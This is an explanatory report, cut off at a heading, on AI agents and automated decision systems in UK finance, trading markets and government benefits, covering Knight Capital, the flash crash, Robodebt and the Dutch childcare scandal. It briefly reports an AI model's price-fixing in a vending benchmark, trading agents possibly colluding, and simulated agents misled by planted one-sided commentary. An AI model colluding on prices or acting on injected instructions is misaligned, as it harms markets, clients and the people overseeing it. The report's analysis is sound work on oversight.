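The best figures on how much authority financial firms have given agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. It drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 answered the full survey, including the questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results for the 105:

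| What the firm reported | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Firms could report more than one kind of agent, and the most common kinds were for office productivity and coding. For each of the most sensitive activities, such as making payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes, no more than 9% of firms used agents or planned to within a year.

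Two firms out of 105 is a very small number, and it doesn't measure how much money their agents control. The survey also describes only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Although 94% of the firms surveyed had a general AI policy, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for the systems they had built, but only 24% did for those they bought. A bank may therefore be able to explain its supplier's agent little better than a customer's, though it at least has a contract with the supplier and can usually switch the agent off.

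### From approving payments to setting limits

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, adopts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues and applies them to money:

| The person's role | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI summarises a product's terms | Is the summary accurate? |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI compare savings accounts together | Is the AI steering the choice? |
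| Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Will the person challenge a bad recommendation? |
| Approver | AI prepares a transfer for the person to approve | Did someone set the right permissions? |
| Observer | AI makes transfers within agreed limits and keeps a log | Did the person really consent, and can they get the money back? |

One agent can occupy several of these levels. In the Hyundai Card trial, a person was an observer for deals within the limits but could become an approver for larger ones. Mills expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls to actions that are valuable or matter a lot to the customer. He doesn't predict that every service will reach the last level, and he doubts that full autonomy would fit current regulation or what the British public wants.

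An observer will find it much harder to judge whether a customer consented to a payment when the customer agreed to limits in advance, not to each payment. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep £500 in their current account and move the rest into an account that requires 90 days' notice to withdraw. Six months later they lose their job and need the money. Every transfer followed the instruction, but the customer might have refused the latest one if the agent had asked. An agent could reduce this problem by asking again after a sudden drop in income, or by moving money only into accounts that allow immediate withdrawals.

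Demand for these services already exists. Mills found that one in five British adults are open to AI making financial decisions for them, and that about £300 billion sits in accounts paying low interest. However, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on financial advice from general-purpose AI tools.

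The FCA is acting on six of the review's seven recommendations. It plans a framework covering an agent's identity, the authority it has been given, who is accountable and how it carries out transactions. It also expects firms to report serious AI failures and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because a blocked payment can reveal the same fault as a successful theft without anyone losing money.

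Banks give staff spending limits and require a second signature on large payments, but these controls may be less reliable for agents. A second agent that approves a payment may miss the first agent's mistake if both run on the same model, as happened with Claudius and its chief executive. A bank also can't deter an agent with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, so it has to rely more on limits that the payment system enforces.

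## Trading: when many agents act alike

A cap on payments limits what a company can lose through its agent, whatever other companies' agents do. A cap protects traders less because they share a price. Each sale pushes the price down slightly for everyone, so thousands of sales at once can cause a crash even if each is within its seller's limits. A single firm's system can also run out of control. The "flash crash" of 2010 and Knight Capital's losses in 2012 illustrate these dangers, though both involved programs that followed fixed rules, not modern AI agents.

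### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the router sent out millions of unintended orders. The US securities regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) traces this to an update Knight had installed over the previous few days.

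The update was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. This old function used to count the shares it traded and stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders without stopping. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't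 want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had several chances to prevent or stop this. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff saw the account growing as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

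Knight also had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading, and one attempted fix removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg there too. The firm's own engineers were working on ordinary code that they could read line by line. Finding out why a language model placed an order would probably take longer. A firm that can stop its system within seconds can look for the cause after trading has stopped.

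An automatic position limit would have helped far more than a faster diagnosis. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If the router had refused new orders once those positions reached $100 million, it would have stopped after about 40 seconds. At the same rate of loss, the accident would have cost around $7 million.

An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have such controls. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under this rule. The firm could have learned from a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

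### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) puts the temporary loss in market value at nearly $1 trillion.

US regulators later described how it happened. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold shares or contracts only briefly, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. These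 resales raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and soon began to recover. Trading in individual shares remained disrupted because many firms' systems had paused automatically after the sudden price moves. With so few firms still offering to trade, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

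Economists still disagree about how much the fund's order contributed, and US prosecutors also blamed a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. The crash did not require any program to malfunction. The fund's program sold at the rate its owner had chosen, the high-frequency traders avoided holding too much, and the firms that paused trading did so to protect themselves. Testing any of these systems alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

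### Why similar agents are riskier together

The programs in the flash crash followed quite different rules. AI agents could add another danger by making the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose 100 funds trade the same share through agents, and each agent sometimes buys too much and sometimes sells too much. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out. If the agents tend to err in the same direction, the errors add up. Let σ be the standard deviation of one agent's error (roughly its typical size), and let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For N agents, the standard deviation of the average error is:

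σ√(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)

| Correlation (r) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32σ | 0.10σ | 0.03σ |
| 0.1 | 0.44σ | 0.33σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.5 | 0.74σ | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |

As the number of agents grows, 1/N shrinks towards zero while r stays the same, so the typical size of the average error never falls below σ√r. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 agents cancel out only about as much error as two independent agents would. If each fund's typical error is $1 million of shares, the combined error of all 100 is typically $10 million when they are independent and $71 million when r is 0.5. A regulator who checked each fund separately would find a typical error of $1 million in both cases.

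A correlation of 0.5 may be realistic. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the share's fair value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the fair value, and compared the rest. About half the remaining variance was common to the models, which corresponds to a correlation just under 0.5. Not all of this variance is error, since a model may have good reason to react to a trend, but those reactions also add up if the models react alike.

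Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and whether the same company had made both models made no significant difference. The evidence is weaker than the statistical tests suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a separate measurement in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.7 between forecasters.

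The survey of UK financial firms found that they relied considerably on the same suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest providers of AI models accounted for 54% of the model-provider relationships that firms reported. If Ross and colleagues are right, using more suppliers would help less than one might hope, because even very different models could react alike to the same news.

### Language models in simulated markets

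Acting alike is harmless, even useful, when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in a single share for 100 rounds. The share's fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and later dropped to $90. At first, all the traders bought and sold at random. The more of them the researchers replaced with copies of one language model, the closer the price stayed to the fair value. With no random traders left, the average gap between the price and the fair value was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

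The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary per round, all saying that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral commentary, all three had done so every time.

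The test was harsh because the commentary was unanimous, which real commentary rarely is, and included an explicit instruction to trade on the lower value. The comparison also favoured the random traders, who couldn't read the commentary and so couldn't be misled by it. Human traders might have been misled too. The result is good evidence that shared false information can make agents destabilise a market they would otherwise stabilise, but poor evidence that they would do worse than people.

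Wang and Saxena found that agents could deepen a crash even without false information. They measured how three newer models traded, then simulated a market containing hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. In a crash the size of the one in 2010, the price fell 9.2% without the agents and 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell.

Agents can also cause trouble when they differ. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a simulated market, both alone and in mixed groups. Price bubbles sometimes formed in the mixed groups even though only a minority of the agents tended to produce bubbles by themselves. The more advanced models adapted their forecasts to what the others were doing, which could earn them higher profits at the expense of simpler models but could also make prices more volatile. So if a regulator persuaded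 firms to use a wider variety of models, that would reduce the danger from agents acting alike, but bubbles and volatility might still occur.

None of these experiments can show how large a real crash would be. The market that Ross and colleagues built, for example, had only one share, and nothing the agents did could change its fair value. Real traders can move their money elsewhere, and a company whose share price collapses may find it harder to borrow, which makes it worth less.

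### The Bank of England's position

On June 30, 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers in Portugal that the rules might need to change. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. If a person had to approve every trade, an agent that traded once a second would need 23,400 approvals in a US trading day.

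Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents reacted to the same trigger in the same way, they could make a market under stress more volatile. She argued that regulators should therefore ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. She said the Bank could explore measures including market-wide limits or halts for use "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

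Seers, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the speech could mark a shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. In January a committee of British MPs had accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden rejected the accusation in an April letter to the committee.

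That letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), also gave the Bank's clearest finding on the present danger, which was that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risk was likely to rise, possibly fast. The autumn survey of UK firms fits this, since few used agents to execute trades. The survey didn't cover private investors, some of whom already use agents. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, had more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents by September 2026. This number doesn't show how much money the agents control.

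The Bank of England sounded more worried by November. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could also collude or threaten liquidity, the ease of buying and selling without moving the price. Claude Opus 5's price-fixing in Vending-Bench makes the worry about collusion more plausible, though running a vending machine business is very different from trading on a stock exchange.

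The Bank is building a simulated market with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers based on language models with others that follow fixed rules. Researchers will vary the conditions to see how the models interpret information and divide their money, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was just starting in June and had no results yet.

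Breeden also suggested studying whether agents' objectives could include public goals such as financial stability. A fund would have little reason to adopt such an agent voluntarily. If its agent held on to falling shares to help stabilize the market while competitors sold, the fund's clients would take the loss.

### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

A pre-trade limit is a software check on each order before it reaches an exchange. The software can refuse an order that is too large, repeats an earlier one, is priced too far from the market or would take the firm's total position past a set amount. But a limit can't stop orders it doesn't cover. Knight's router capped the prices of many orders, but not the 212 that started the trouble, because they had arrived before the market opened.

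Even a well-designed limit protects against only one firm's mistakes. Suppose 100 funds are each allowed to sell up to $10 million of one company's stock in a day. If their agents all react to the same headline, $1 billion of sell orders could arrive together without any fund breaking its limit.

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. It can't reverse trades that have already happened, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought. If the switch isn't automatic, a firm may hesitate to use it on a system that normally makes money. Many firms may have no switch. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. None of the 15 academic designs for trading agents they examined described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to finish its answer.

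Kill switches can make a crash worse if many firms use them at once. A fund that stops its agent during a crash protects itself, but it also removes a possible buyer, as the firms that paused in 2010 did. A stop-loss, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, has a similar problem. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, warns that similar agents could trigger their stop-losses together and add to volatility.

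A circuit breaker is a rule or device that automatically halts activity when a set limit is crossed, and in a market it applies to everyone. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares. Each share now has a price band, which for most large companies extends 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted the market four times in March 2020.

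Halting trading gives people time to check whether a rumour is true and decide whether to buy at the lower price. A halt might help less when the traders are AI agents. If 400 agents sold because of a false headline and nobody corrects it during the halt, the same agents may well reread it and sell again when trading resumes.

A badly designed circuit breaker can encourage selling. In January 2016 China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Once prices had dropped 5%, investors had good reason to sell before the fall reached 7%. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it.

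Circuit breakers also respond only to sharp price moves in the markets they cover. A bubble that builds over months won't trigger one, nor will a share that stays overpriced because every agent makes the same mistake. Currency trading between banks has no common circuit breaker. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a false headline crashed the price in every run with 400 agents, but the pause for individual shares didn't start in any of 300 headline runs. The agents' sell orders had all arrived within one round of decisions. Automatic halts that didn't wait for the model, combined with hard loss limits outside it, prevented the crash.

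All these controls act only after an order or a price has gone wrong, so Ross and colleagues propose testing beforehand how alike firms' agents are. A regulator could give the same few hundred scenarios to every agent that trades a large amount, estimate the correlation, and use the formula to calculate how much of their error would cancel out. The test could miss a similarity that appears only in an unusual crisis, and firms would have to let the regulator run their agents. Firms may also have little interest in the result, because each wants the most capable model it can get, even if the market would be safer with more variety.

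## Automated debt and fraud decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

A government that uses one program to decide hundreds of thousands of cases can repeat the same mistake in many of them, much as many firms' trading agents can make the same mistake at once. The best-known examples are Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Robodebt applied a simple rule to tax records, and the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which benefit claims its officials would check. Neither system was an AI agent, but both are useful precedents because some governments now plan to give agents this kind of work.

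### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Australians on social security benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared those totals with the earnings people reported and treated a difference as a reason to investigate. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year.

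In 2015 the department began replacing these reviews with a procedure that needed as little staff time as possible. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later investigated the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints its account of how the procedure worked:

1. The department compared the income an employer had reported with the income the person had reported.
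2. If the figures differed, it told the person to go online and explain why.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given.
4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received in a fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty.
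5. The department took the money from the person's benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose Maria earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year. She then loses her job and receives benefits for the 13 fortnights from January to June. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Her employer reports paying her $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

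| January to June | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

Maria owes nothing, but the department demands $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty. She would have got the same debt if she had logged in and correctly confirmed that she earned $26,000 that year. The letters didn't warn people that this could happen.

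Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed the government's data for the inquiry. But according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he found that almost nobody on benefits who had earnings earned a completely stable amount, and that many people received benefits for only part of a year.

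Robodebt presumed that a debt existed and left the recipient to disprove it, reversing the normal rule that whoever claims a debt must prove it. Disproving it sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had since closed. Many letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to calculate most debts from averaged income. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

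The department also expanded the scheme far too quickly, without having properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which was as many cases as its officers had reviewed in a year.

### The warnings and the bill

Averaging was easy to understand, and plenty of people explained to the government what was wrong with it. The Royal Commission's findings include these warnings:

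| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not fit the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 | A national welfare organisation told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging |
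| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging wasn't permissible | The department responsible for benefits policy never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for one woman's debt | The department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end her court case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averages alone weren't enough | The government stopped relying on averages alone two months later |

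Ministers had a strong reason not to listen, because they expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from averaging. A clearer explanation of the calculation would have helped Maria appeal, but probably wouldn't have changed the minds of officials who already had a clear explanation.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government announced refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay another A$112 million in a class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021.

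The inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared. In June 2026 Beach, a Federal Court judge, approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation. People who repaid a false debt can generally take A$1,750 without further evidence, or claim more for losses they can show. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, close relatives who became mentally ill as a result may also claim. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. Returning the money doesn't fully reverse a wrong debt, because it can't undo the years of distress, and Beach wrote that no sum could make up for them.

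### The Dutch risk scores

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In the 2010s, it often demanded all the money back over a small error. For example, a parent who had received €15,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld this practice until October 2019.

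The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which of thousands of claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect claims, then gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In 2021 the newspaper *Trouw* reported that low-income families had also been more likely to face checks.

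The official reviewing a claim could see its documents and knew that the model had rated it risky, but not why. She couldn't tell whether the score reflected a suspicious invoice or the parent's nationality, so she couldn't discount nationality. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, the model's selection of claims could not be examined by either the official or the parent.

Biased selection can be impossible to see in any single decision. Suppose 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign parents make paperwork errors at the same rate, 5%. If officials check a random 2% of the Dutch parents and 10% of the foreign ones, they will find about 10 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. Officials could correctly cite a real error in all 60 decisions. But the foreign parents would be five times as likely to lose their benefit, and only someone who compared the groups would notice.

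Opacity explains only part of the harm, though. People set the strict repayment rule and chose many of the investigations. Anti-fraud teams sometimes suspected every family that used a suspect childcare agency. In one such case, which the Dutch National Ombudsman examined in 2017, officials had stopped payments to 232 families. A transparent risk model would not have helped those families, because people had selected them.

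A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. It offered each affected parent at least €30,000, cancelled many of their debts, and set up a further procedure for those who had lost more. With a flat sum, parents don't have to prove small losses to an authority they have good reason to distrust, but someone who lost a house needs much more than €30,000. Tens of thousands of parents have qualified, and assessing the larger claims has taken years.

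### What public law requires

A shop can refuse someone a discount without pointing to a law that allows it, giving a reason or offering an appeal. Private firms do have some similar duties. They must obey discrimination law, for example, and in some countries lenders must explain why they refused a loan. But an unhappy customer can usually go to another shop, whereas a person who needs a benefit has only one government to ask, and that government can take money from their tax refund. Public law therefore generally makes five demands of a decision like Maria's, and both governments fell short on most of them:

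| Requirement | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority: an agency may do only what the law allows | No law allowed the department to prove a debt by averaging alone | Courts accepted the strict repayment rule until 2019, but the authority had no right to use nationality in its scores |
| Reasons: the person can find out why the agency decided as it did | Debt notices didn't explain the calculation | Officials didn't know the reasons for a score, and some parents who asked for their files got pages almost entirely blacked out |
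| A hearing: the person can respond before the decision | Many people never received the letter or didn't understand its consequences | Officials stopped some payments before hearing from the parents |
| Appeal: an independent body can overturn the decision | The tribunal cancelled individual debts, but the department kept averaging | For years, the courts upheld the strict rule |
| Equal treatment: differences need a lawful justification | One rule covered everybody but mostly harmed people with irregular earnings | Being foreign could raise a parent's score |

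The duty to give reasons varies between countries. Dutch law requires every administrative decision to rest on sound reasons, which the agency must normally state. Australian judges have not recognised a general duty to give reasons, but statutes entitle people to request them for many decisions, including social security decisions. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes the duty on the EU's own institutions.

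The department can give Maria a reason for its decision without explaining its program. She needs only a sentence such as "we assumed that you earned $1,000 in each fortnight from January to June", which she could immediately show to be false. The same sentence would let a tribunal see that the department had relied on an assumption when the law required her actual earnings.

Even a full explanation of a learned model's score might not legally justify a decision based on it. Suppose an agency knew that a parent scored 0.9 because people with her income and family size often make mistakes. That might justify checking her claim, provided the selection didn't discriminate. But the agency couldn't take back her benefit unless an official found an error in her own claim, because no law makes people repay money for resembling others who made mistakes. An agency can therefore use a somewhat opaque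 model much more safely to choose whom to check than to decide who owes money, as long as someone regularly tests its selections and the check does little harm.

### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly serious way. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Governments usually need the last exception. Dutch law grants it for decisions necessary for a public task, but not if they rest on profiling, the use of personal data to predict or judge things about someone. A decision made by a fixed rule like Robodebt's might therefore qualify, if it were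 otherwise lawful, but one based on the risk scores would not.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything while the lender claimed not to know how the score worked.

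The judgment concerned a private contract, but similar reasoning could apply to benefits. The scoring would probably count as the decision if officials stopped payments mainly because of a high score, but probably not if they used the score only to choose which file to review and then decided based on the documents in it. A court would need to know what officials did in practice, which the authority's written procedure might not show.

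In February 2025 the same court decided what kind of explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The developer must control the system's risks, test the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The authority must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep logs, tell people it uses the system, and assess the effects on their fundamental rights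 before first using it. People can ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, but an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, authorities and developers must make any high-risk systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. The amendment didn't separately postpone the right to an explanation, but that right depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Until then, people affected by an automated benefit decision have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

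A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if a person is involved in its decisions. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people, so the Dutch model would very likely count as high-risk.

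The EU's AI Act probably would not have covered Robodebt, which made false claims against 433,000 people. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, which is such a rule. The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions would have covered the scheme because it applies to any automated processing of personal data. Lawmakers who want to prevent another Robodebt need rules that depend on how a decision affects people, whatever technology produces it.

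### Are human officials any better?

Human administration is also slow, inconsistent and opaque. In 2024 Americans who applied for disability benefits waited more than seven months on average for a first decision. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), Maestas, Mullen and Strand compared examiners who received similar claims, and estimated that the outcome could depend on the examiner for about 23% of applicants. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported that Colombian asylum seekers won 88% of their cases before one judge in the Miami immigration court and 5% before another. Each judge could write down reasons for every decision, but an applicant could not learn from those reasons that the other judge would have decided differently.

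This is a good argument for automating some public decisions, since a program would at least give identical claims the same result, and would be much faster. But consistency helps only if the rule is right. Suppose 100 officers decide 4,000 cases each, and one of them wrongly thinks that income should be averaged. That mistake affects at most 4,000 people, and a supervisor may notice that this officer finds far more debts than the others. If a program contains the same mistake, it can affect all 400,000 people, and there are no other officers' results to compare it with.

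Adding a person to review results at the end may not help much. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that designers have already made the most important choices by the time an official reviews a result. His main example is an imaginary city, but the two real cases support him. Somebody had decided to average incomes and to count nationality as a risk before any official opened a file. But the officers whom Robodebt replaced would probably have caught Maria's false debt, because they could ask her employer when she had worked. A person who only approves the computer's answer, without gathering new facts, has little to compare it with.

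One large advantage of automation is that correcting a faulty rule corrects it for everyone. Australia wasted that advantage, because the department could have stopped the program and looked for every similar case the first time the tribunal ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. Instead, it treated each ruling as one person's problem. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so the next person to appeal might never learn of them.

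The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important social security decisions, and that the agency have a system for bringing such cases to its senior officials. It also recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions and plain-language explanations of how they work. Independent experts should have access to the rules and algorithms, it said, and a body should have the power to audit them. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

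An auditor could have found Robodebt's error quickly, but the government's own lawyers had already raised it before the scheme began. Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. An auditor that could only publish its findings might also have been ignored, so it would be much more useful if it could suspend a program while a court decided whether the program was lawful.

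## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of government on agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents by April 2028, whereas Robodebt automated one kind of decision in one department. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the plan on April 23, 2026. He wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. The government will judge ministries partly on how fast they make the change. Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, also has its own plan to build an AI-based government by 2027, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*.

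### From announcement to strategy

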